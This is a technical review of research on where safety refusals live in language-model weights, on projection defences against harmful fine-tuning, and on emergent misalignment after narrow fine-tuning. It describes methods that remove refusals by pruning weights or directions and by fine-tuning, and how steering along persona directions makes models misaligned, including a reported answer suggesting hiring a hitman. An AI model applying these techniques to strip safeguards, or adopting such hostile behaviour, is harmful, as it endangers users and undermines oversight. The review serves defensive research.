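Springer and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both found that a few weight directions account for most of the sensitivity of refusals. An engineer could hope to preserve refusals of dangerous requests by keeping later fine-tuning out of those directions, or to add safety through directions that mathematics, coding and general knowledge don't use. Both approaches would work only if safety and other abilities depended on largely different directions, which doesn't follow from this finding alone.

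### Weights that only refusals need

The best early evidence came from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored every weight in Llama2-7B-chat twice, once for its importance to refusals and once for its importance to ordinary instructions. Each score was |w · ∂L/∂w|, the first-order estimate of how much the loss changes if the weight w is set to zero. They then deleted less than 3 per cent of the weights, choosing ones that scored high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. The model then complied with nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 before.

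Guessing would give about 0.375 on these tests, so a model at 0.5 has lost about two fifths of its ability above chance. Deleting directions instead of single weights separated safety from other abilities more cleanly. The team took the six leading directions for refusals in each matrix, projected out the 96 leading directions for ordinary instructions, and deleted what remained. The model then complied with 71 per cent of harmful requests, and its accuracy was still 0.58.

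When Wei and colleagues skipped the projection and deleted only the one direction, out of 4,096, that mattered most for refusals, accuracy fell to 0.38. The directions that matter most for refusals therefore also matter for other abilities, and only what remains after removing this overlap is separable.

Deleting weights shows which ones the model's current refusals depend on, but fine-tuning can make a model comply by changing other weights. Wei and colleagues froze the 67 per cent of weights most important to refusals and fine-tuned the rest on 100 Alpaca examples. The model complied with 89 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 94 per cent without freezing. Freezing helped more when the model was fine-tuned on only 10 examples, lowering compliance from 53 to 23 per cent.

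*Safety at One Shot* also reports that the gradient from one safety example spans nearly the same few directions as the gradient from a whole batch, so different safety examples seem to change a model in much the same way. This may make those directions easier to find, but it doesn't show that other kinds of training avoid them.

### Subspaces built from weight differences

Some defences, such as SafeLoRA, find their safety directions by subtracting the weights of a base model from those of its aligned version, which the developer has trained to be helpful and safe. As Vishnubhotla and colleagues explain, SafeLoRA then projects a finished LoRA update onto the resulting subspace wherever the update and its projection differ too much. It needs no training data. A related method, AsFT, constrains the updates during training. But the difference between the aligned and base models also includes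 whatever the developer taught the model about following instructions.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether such subspaces are specific to safety. They used Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and three sizes of Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. For each weight matrix, they computed

Δ = W_aligned − W_base

and its singular value decomposition, which splits Δ into perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the change each accounts for. The first k of these directions on the output side form the candidate safety subspace, and projection splits any later fine-tuning update into a part inside it and a part outside it. To get a difference that contains less general instruction, they also fine-tuned two of the base models on safe answers alone and repeated the analysis with those weights in place of W_aligned.

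One control used k directions picked at random from the same decomposition, and another used k directions from a random matrix. If the leading directions were specific to safety, they should affect harmful training much more than useful training, and the random directions should not.

### Useful and harmful learning along the same directions

In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. They kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. The squared length of that part grew in proportion to k, at about the same rate for the leading directions and the controls, and for both kinds of training, so neither kind of update was concentrated in the leading directions.

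The effects on behaviour did differ. The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions, either the leading ones or a random choice from the same decomposition. Mathematics is the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K. Harmfulness is another model's rating, from 1 to 5, of the answers to harmful requests.

| | Mathematics, before and after full update | Leading quarter | Random quarter | Harmfulness, before and after full update | Leading quarter | Random quarter |
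|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47, 61 | 53 | 50 | 1.55, 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61, 72 | 64 | 63 | 1.47, 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74, 81 | 74 | 75 | 1.30, 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13, 36 | 21 | 16 | 2.80, 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20, 30 | 24 | 23 | 1.74, 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

The leading quarter of the directions raised harmfulness more than a random quarter did in all five models, and improved mathematics more in four of them. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify whatever the model is learning, useful or harmful.

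The leading directions may contribute slightly more to harmfulness than to mathematical ability. Averaged over the five models, the leading quarter produced about 38 per cent of the full rise in harmfulness and 29 per cent of the full gain in mathematics, while the random quarter produced 17 and 19 per cent. However, several of the differences in mathematics are only about a point, which is roughly the size of the sampling error. A useful defence would need directions that carry most of the harm and little of the benefit, and these directions are far from meeting that requirement. The harm was also not concentrated in a few directions, since the leading 1 per cent accounted for at most 13 per cent of the rise in any of the five models.

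The second experiment was closer to a real defence. The team fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful answers, then removed the part of the update inside the subspace. As they removed more directions, both mathematical ability and harmfulness fell. Removing the leading directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random ones did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. In the two Qwen models they checked, general knowledge stayed stable and refusals of harmless requests stayed rare, so neither a general breakdown nor blanket refusal can explain the result.

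*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares several defences and shows the same trade-off in SafeLoRA. After Qwen-2-7B was fine-tuned on mathematics with some harmful examples mixed in, SafeLoRA lowered its rate of harmful answers from 30.0 to 10.4 per cent. But it also undid nearly all the learning: accuracy fell from 66.4 to 50.4 per cent, and the model had scored 49.0 per cent before fine-tuning. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, SafeLoRA preserved the learning, but 36.0 per cent of answers were still harmful.

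This is interference from shared directions. Nothing in these experiments requires curvature or a nonlinear response in later layers.

### Overlapping subspaces and readable concepts

Ponkshe and colleagues then asked whether some other subspace might hold safety alone. For two updates, they took the leading directions of each, Q₁ and Q₂, and computed

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. The result is 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 if one contains the other. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite ways, so if safety had its own subspace, their updates should overlap the most. In the aligned models, the strongest overlap was between useful and harmful updates.

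That could reflect the training procedure, because the useful and harmful runs shared starting weights and settings, whereas the developers' alignment training started from different weights. The models tuned only on safe answers give a fairer test. In those models, the useful update overlapped with the safety update much more than the harmful update did, although the useful and harmful runs both started from the same safety-tuned weights.

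In the last experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 mathematics prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets through the models and measured how much the leading directions of the activations overlapped between datasets. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics set. The researchers take this as evidence that models do not separate safe from unsafe inputs linearly.

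Harmful and harmless prompts can be easy to tell apart even when the leading directions of their activations overlap heavily. Suppose harmless prompts produce activations near (10, 1) and harmful ones near (10, −1). The leading directions of the two groups have an overlap of 0.96, but the sign of the second coordinate separates the groups perfectly. Wei and colleagues found that, for more than half of the attention heads in Llama2-7B-chat, a linear classifier using only that head's activations could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95 per cent accuracy.

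Ponkshe and colleagues accept that engineers can find directions in a particular model that switch refusals on or off. They dispute the further claim that a stable subspace encodes safety and nothing else. Their experiments support this objection well for the leading directions of weight differences, but provide less evidence about subspaces found in other ways, such as from a layer's inputs on harmful prompts.

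### Adding safety while protecting general ability

Two projection methods reportedly make a model safer with little loss of its other abilities. Because they protect general ability while adding safety, they only need enough directions that general tasks don't use. They don't need a safety subspace.

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies AlphaEdit's null-space idea to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and another model rewards the safe ones. The method computes each layer's approximate null space from 1,000 samples of common-sense, mathematics and coding text, with an eigenvalue cut-off of 0.0005, and projects every safety gradient onto that space.

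On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate of harmful answers fell from 13.8 to 0.5 per cent on HarmBench and from 41.9 to 19.5 per cent on SORRY-Bench. None of seven general scores fell by more than 0.1 points. Llama3-8B-Instruct also became safer, but its instruction-following score fell from 96.2 to 93.2.

Projection largely allowed reinforcement learning to make the models safe without damaging their general ability. Ordinary reinforcement learning without any constraint made the models safe but damaged general ability. Adding the usual penalty for departing from the original model's predictions protected general ability but prevented much of the gain in safety.

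Safety and general ability still conflicted to some extent. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of general samples from 500 to 2,000, general ability improved but safety got worse, because more samples leave a smaller null space. Part of the useful safety update must therefore lie in directions that general tasks also use. The seven general tests don't directly measure how often the models refuse harmless requests, a common side effect of safety training.

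Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, protect gradient directions instead of layer outputs, much as the unlearning methods do. Their method, OGPSA, computes one gradient on examples of helpful answers and another on examples of truthful ones. It then removes the part of each safety gradient that lies in their span. Sun and colleagues stress that the result is local and first-order, concerns the chosen reference losses, and "should not be read as a global guarantee" for other abilities.

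The table shows scores before safety training, after supervised training followed by training on preferred answers, and after the same training with projection. Higher scores are better throughout.

| | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Safety training | With projection | Llama3.1-8B: original | Safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, StrongReject | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
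| Safety, WildChat | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| Following instructions, IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Short factual questions, SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| General knowledge, MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |

The recovery in instruction following is the most convincing benefit. The headline figure is less informative. It is the average gain over ten benchmarks, which rises from 34.0 to 42.7 per cent on Qwen and from 19.7 to 33.0 per cent on Llama. Because it averages relative changes, a test on which the original model scored 3 per cent counts as much as one on which it scored 70. SimpleQA alone accounts for about 86 per cent of the improvement on Qwen, and for more than all of it on Llama because the other nine benchmarks together got slightly worse.

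The OGPSA experiments also directly test whether a first-order projection goes out of date. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen on preferences alone and recomputed the reference gradients every five steps, the model scored 3.35 per cent on SimpleQA. When they computed the gradients only once, it scored 1.50 per cent, no better than the 1.57 per cent without projection. The weights had apparently moved far enough for the gradients to change direction, so the fixed projection no longer protected this ability.

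The SimpleQA score was 1.94 with only the helpfulness gradient and 3.17 with only the truthfulness gradient. The method thus protected factual recall mainly when one of its reference gradients came from truthful answers.

### Protecting safety during later training

GuardSpace, a method by Zhang and colleagues, aims to preserve a model's refusals when someone else fine-tunes it. It uses AlphaEdit's projection with several hundred harmful prompts in place of Wikipedia text, so that later updates leave each layer's response to those prompts unchanged. It also freezes the weight components that contribute most on harmful prompts and trains the least relevant ones.

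In the main test, harmful examples made up a tenth of the mathematics training data. Ordinary LoRA raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 2.4 to 56.0 per cent and its mathematics accuracy from 13.8 to 23.8 per cent. With GuardSpace, the rate was 3.6 per cent and accuracy was 28.0 per cent. Removing the projection raised the rate to 52.0 per cent, while removing the special choice of trainable components raised it to 5.2 per cent, so the projection accounted for nearly all of the reduction in harmful answers. On Qwen-2-7B, GuardSpace reduced the rate from 30.0 to 3.2 per cent and lowered accuracy by one point, while SafeLoRA lowered accuracy by 16 points.

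These results are the strongest evidence against Ponkshe and colleagues' prediction that projection defences will lose about as much usefulness as harm. The results probably differ because the subspaces Ponkshe and colleagues tested limit how a layer's output can change, whereas GuardSpace limits which inputs the update responds to. In the earlier example, the model can still learn from the harmless activation (10, 1) when the update ignores the harmful one (10, −1), because about a fifth of the harmless vector's length lies in the remaining direction. The update has to be about five times as large to have the same effect.

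As with AlphaEdit, the null space is probably only approximate, because the main results used 520 prompts. If each had eight or more tokens, they would supply more input vectors than the 4,096 coordinates of most layers in Llama-2-7B. The rate of harmful answers was 24.8 per cent with 120 prompts and fell to between 4 and 6 per cent with more than about 220. Zhang and colleagues measured harmful answers and accuracy on the training task, so their results don't show whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests.

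Other defences are meant to keep a model's internal representations close to the original without singling out particular inputs or directions. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, found that a model can become much more harmful while the total drift of its representations stays nearly constant. Limiting total drift therefore does not ensure safety, because it does not control the direction of the drift.

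Their alternative constrains the final hidden state, the vector from which the model chooses the first word of its answer. They record this vector in the original model for a few harmful requests, then penalise the squared distance between the current and recorded vectors during fine-tuning. With eight such requests, the average rate of harmful answers from Llama3.1-8B over four fine-tuning tasks was 5.7 per cent, compared with 70.7 per cent without the penalty, and average performance on the tasks was unchanged at 78. The method needs neither a linear approximation nor a separate safety subspace in the weights, because it measures the actual change in the vector throughout training. But it directly constrains the model only on the recorded requests, and the evidence that it also works for other requests is experimental.

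### Choosing training data under a drift budget

An engineer can also limit interference before training starts by choosing examples whose combined gradient avoids sensitive directions. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, first work out the ideal weight change d. If g is the gradient of the loss on the target task and F is the Fisher matrix for a reference set of prompts, they

maximise −g · d subject to ½dᵀFd ≤ ρ and ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

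The budget ρ limits the predicted change in the model's answers to the reference prompts, and ε keeps the step small enough for the approximations to hold. When both limits restrict the step, the solution points along

−(F + αI)⁻¹g,

with α > 0 set by the two limits. This shrinks movement in sensitive directions without forbidding it. If F has eigenvalues 100 and 1, the gradient is (1, 1) and α is 1, the step is about fifty times as long in the second direction as in the first. The method then selects training examples whose combined gradient comes close to this ideal step.

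The predicted drift correlated well with the measured divergence from the original model. When Jung and colleagues varied the settings, the rank correlation was 0.97 in a medical task and 0.67 in an emotional support task. In a coding task, the selected data caused 31 to 60 per cent less divergence than the full dataset across five models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights.

The benefit depended on how far the target and reference tasks shared directions. In the medical task, 77 per cent of the candidate examples would have improved the target partly through directions to which the reference answers were sensitive. With SAFE-DRIFT, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell by 3.8 points, compared with 6.2 to 8.3 for other ways of choosing data. But medical accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 to 3.9. In the emotional-support task, where only 8 per cent of examples had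 this overlap, mathematics and general knowledge improved under every method, and most under SAFE-DRIFT. These figures are averages over three runs, and many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

Jung and colleagues protected scores for social bias, truthfulness, mathematics and general knowledge, and did not test refusals. An engineer could include harmful requests in the reference set, but the budget would cover only behaviour that the set represents. The calculation also treats all of fine-tuning as a single step with fixed gradients. Jung and colleagues consider this reasonable for supervised fine-tuning but less so for reinforcement learning, which can move the weights much further from their starting point.

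## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning a model on answers with one narrow fault, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it give hostile or harmful answers on subjects absent from the training data. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from the loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning because these models typically still refuse openly harmful requests, even though they give harmful answers to innocent ones.

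### Insecure code and hostile answers

The main evidence comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests. Each answer was code with a security flaw, without comment or explanation. On held-out requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, while the original rarely did.

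The team then asked eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. The team discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the remaining answers as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. For example, the fine-tuned model suggested hiring a hitman when a user said they had had enough of their husband. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original model. The rate was about 50 per cent for the more capable GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

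The rate of misalignment depends on the questions asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that the original study of GPT-4o found a rate of only 6 per cent on a larger set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues trained three kinds of control model. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training data asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class. None became misaligned in a way similar to the original insecure-code model. The team hypothesises that the intent implied by the data matters, not just the code. The third control is the most interesting for a linear analysis because its answers are identical to those in the original insecure-code data and only the requests differ.

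### Why training can prefer the broad change

The result surprised researchers who expected narrow data to make a narrow change, but narrow data can cause a broad change even in a linear model with two weights, n and s. Suppose the model's tendency to give bad answers is n + 2s on code and 2s on everything else. Increasing n alone would be enough to teach it bad code. But the gradient on the code examples is (1, 2), so a training step of size η raises n by η and s by 2η. The tendency then rises by 5η on code and by 4η on every other subject, so four fifths of the change carries over to subjects that weren't in the training data.

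*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives much the same explanation for real models. A model learns many kinds of character from its pre-training text, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the training loss because it makes the faulty training answers more likely, but it also makes the character's other behaviours more likely.

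In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a training run that would reach the narrow solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced clearly better behaviour outside the training domain at the same or a lower training loss. The two-weight model would predict this result, since changing the learning rate doesn't change which direction is steepest.

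### A direction for misalignment

If a shared direction carries the change, it should be possible to find it. The usual method averages a model's activations over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, then subtracts:

v = mean activation (misaligned) − mean activation (aligned).

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. As Wang and colleagues describe the results, adding the direction v to an aligned model's activations made it misaligned, and removing v from many different misaligned models made them better aligned. The directions from different datasets were very similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8.

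*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect in small models built for studying it, called model organisms, with as few as 0.5 billion weights. A 14-billion-weight model could give misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time and still be coherent 99 per cent of the time. The paper also produced the effect with a rank-one LoRA adapter on a single matrix. This adapter adds baᵀ to the matrix, which shifts the output for an input x by (a · x)b. The shift is always along b, and the input determines only its size and sign. A broad change in behaviour can therefore start from a very simple change to the weights.

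Wang and colleagues at OpenAI searched for directions without choosing a contrast in advance, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They took the 1,000 of GPT-4o's 2.1 million features that had strengthened most after fine-tuning on bad advice and added each in turn to the original model's activations. Ten features were especially effective at inducing misalignment while keeping at most 10 per cent of answers incoherent. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran similar tests on four open-weight models, where single features raised misalignment to as much as 62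 per cent or brought it back almost to normal.

Fine-tuning also weakens useful features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) identifies one that is most active at the start of the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 per cent in every misaligned model tested, but suppressing features of this kind in the original model often did little. A linear score with a threshold could produce this difference. Suppose answers turn hostile when the score is above zero, and each intervention shifts the score by 3. Restoring the feature lowers a misaligned model's score from 2 to −1, which stops the hostile answers, while suppressing it raises the original model's score from −5 to −2, which is still below the threshold.

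Ordinary training reverses the behaviour too. Wang and colleagues' insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 0.1 per cent of the time after 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step, and 0.5 per cent of the time after 35 steps on correct health advice. Training on a different subject helps because it moves the model back along whatever the subjects share. The speed of such reversals may be partly an artefact of answer length, though. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw Qwen2.5-14B recover after only 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

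### Activations and weights

Nadaf tested how much of the effect depends on a small subspace that exists before fine-tuning. The experiment ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, their content could not explain the difference in activations. Nadaf took the few directions that accounted for most of the difference, then either removed them from the activations or added them.

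The table also includes an experiment from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice and then removed single directions from it. The figures are percentages of misaligned answers. They are comparable only within a row, because the two studies used different questions and judges.

| | Without the intervention | With it |
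|---|---|---|
| Olmo: remove its own misalignment direction | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Olmo: remove the direction found in an insecure-code model | 4.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen: remove the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen: remove a random subspace throughout fine-tuning | 27.7 | 27.5 |
| Qwen: remove the persona subspace from the weight gradients | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| Qwen, no fine-tuning: add the persona subspace | 0.0 | 45.4 |

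When Nadaf removed the persona subspace during training, this prevented misalignment completely, but the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for doing so fell from 0.90 to zero. The experiment shows that the subspace matters, but not that the broad behaviour can be separated from the narrow one. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only 36 per cent of the misalignment. The finished model may produce the same answers in other ways, or removal may be a weaker intervention at that stage.

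In the weight-gradient row, the model still moves along a direction that the weights can't learn to write along. Suppose a layer computes Wh and u is a protected direction in its output. Projection ensures that uᵀΔW is zero. But earlier layers have changed too, so the input is now h + δ, and the output moves along u by exactly uᵀWδ, through the original weights. Protecting a direction in the weight updates therefore doesn't protect it in the activations, even without curvature.

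*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (Arturi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for common structure in the weights. Nadaf's results suggest that such structure exists but gives less control. Preventing fine-tuning from changing the weights within a subspace shared by three misaligned models lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 22.6 to 20.9 per cent.

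Nadaf also compared adding task vectors with training on all the data at once. Adding the adapters from four kinds of bad data raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 115.6, about a tenth less than the 128.2 from training on the four together. This close match is weak evidence for linearity, because any varied fine-tuning would have produced most of the increase. Training on a harmless mixture of four subjects raised the same log-probability by 115.2, yet that model gave misaligned answers only 1.0 per cent of the time, compared with 26.9 per cent for the model trained on the bad mixture.

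### Forecasts made before training

If fine-tuning stays in the linear regime, the neural tangent kernel determines how much training on one prompt changes the answer to another. For a single weight matrix, one factor in the kernel is the inner product of the matrix's inputs on the two prompts, so answers should change more for prompts that produce activations similar to those of the training prompts.

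Li and colleagues found this pattern when they measured how far 822 prompts from real conversations lay from the average training prompt in the model's activations before fine-tuning. Over twelve combinations of model and dataset, including newer models such as Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-3-27B, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness after fine-tuning averaged −0.73. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates how well the method predicts harmfulness, because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from earlier activations and explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation.

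Distance also helps explain why the form of the data matters. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when they asked for answers formatted as Python code, which resembles the training data. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice while keeping the content, and misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average. Similarity of form alone does not explain why rewriting insecure code as advice reduced misalignment, since the evaluation questions are ordinary conversation, which is closer to advice than to code.

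How far misalignment spreads may also depend on how well the model already performs the task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in experiments on synthetic tasks, misalignment spread further when it began in tasks the aligned model had learned well, possibly because those tasks share computations with other subjects.

Nadaf made the most direct first-order test, predicting for each of 75 groups of questions how much the first step of training would favour a misaligned answer over an aligned one. The predictions correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes measured up to 375 steps later, so they were a good guide to which groups would change most.

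The gradient at the start captured the general effects of fine-tuning much better than it showed which data are dangerous. It was also a poor guide to how far the answers would move. The fitted slope was almost the same at step 20 and at step 375. If every step had repeated the effect of the first, the slope would have grown about nineteenfold, so most of the predictable movement happened very early. The first step on insecure code favoured misaligned answers only about 7 per cent more than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose. A step on harmless conversation pointed towards misaligned answers more closely than either. After training, the insecure-code models gave 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers and the educational ones 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, so Betley and colleagues' contrast did not appear in this smaller model.

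### More than one direction

Li and colleagues dispute that misalignment has one common direction. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B, the directions from bad medical advice and from the same advice rewritten as code had a cosine of only 0.46. The similarities in earlier work may be high partly because those datasets all consist of people asking for advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) similarly warns that a direction computed from pairs of answers may also encode their content or style.

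A near-zero cosine explains why removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model didn't help, but not why misalignment rose from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. The medical model's activations may have had a negative component along that direction. Removing the direction sets that component to zero, which would push the model towards misalignment.

Fine-tuned models also differ in how they misbehave. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open-weight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could have very different profiles. If fine-tuning always moved models along one direction, models with the same overall rate should misbehave in the same ways. Wang and colleagues had already seen similar variation in GPT-4o. The toxic persona feature produced more advice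 to break the law but no more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm did produce factual errors.

The low cosines and varied profiles don't require a nonlinear explanation, because they would also arise if each dataset mixed the same few directions differently. A single direction summarises similar datasets well, but relying on one to defend against an unknown kind of data is risky.

A simple list of directions does not cover some stranger results. When Li and colleagues appended random tokens to the eight standard questions, which hardly changes their meaning, the average harmfulness of the answers varied by 50 to 75 points out of 100. Distance from the training data did not predict this variation, but a direction fitted to harmfulness scores on other prompts predicted it moderately well, with rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. This erratic behaviour is therefore partly linear in the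 original model's activations, though finding the direction requires models already fine-tuned on the dataset in question.

### Sudden or gradual onset

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* also reported an abrupt change during training, when the adapter's direction turned and the model went from aligned to misaligned. A fixed linear response does not obviously explain this, because each training step should add a little more of the same change in behaviour.

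To detect a turn, one compares the adapter vector at step t with its values five steps earlier and later. The cosine between the two differences is −1 if the path is straight and +1 if it doubles back. Rao and colleagues repeated the measurement on Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice. They reproduced the misalignment and saw a turn near step 200, but the turn did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. Later phases of training also had many turns, whether the model was getting better or worse. The evidence is weakened because they compare turns in a rank-one adapter with misalignment scores from a rank-32 one, but the turn is still not a dependable signal of misalignment.

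In other measurements, the change looks gradual. Betley and colleagues tested checkpoints of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B every ten steps. Models trained on secure and insecure code changed in the same way at first and separated after about 40 steps. Betley and colleagues report that the log-probability of misaligned choices in the insecure-code models rose steadily from then on. In most of Zhang and colleagues' runs, misalignment increased smoothly as the training loss fell.

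A model's answers can seem to change suddenly even when the underlying log-probability rises steadily, as can also happen with refusals. The answers also lagged behind the internal change when Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad data. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5 per cent bad data, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

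The adapter can add a sudden onset of its own. Suppose a weight change w lowers the loss at a constant rate, so the loss is exactly linear in w. Trained directly, w grows in proportion to time. An adapter instead trains two factors with w = ab, and usually starts one of them at zero. With a = 0.1 and b = 0 at the start,

w = 0.005 sinh(2t),

which is 0.02 at t = 1 and 1.0 at t = 3. Tripling the training time multiplies the change by 56. In a real adapter a is a vector that starts in a random direction, and it turns as the learned part outgrows the random part, so a turn and a burst of growth can arrive together.

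An abrupt onset in a rank-one adapter is therefore weak evidence that the model itself has a sharp boundary. Researchers could test whether the onset is still at all abrupt by training the full matrix on the same data and recording log-probabilities as well as judged answers.
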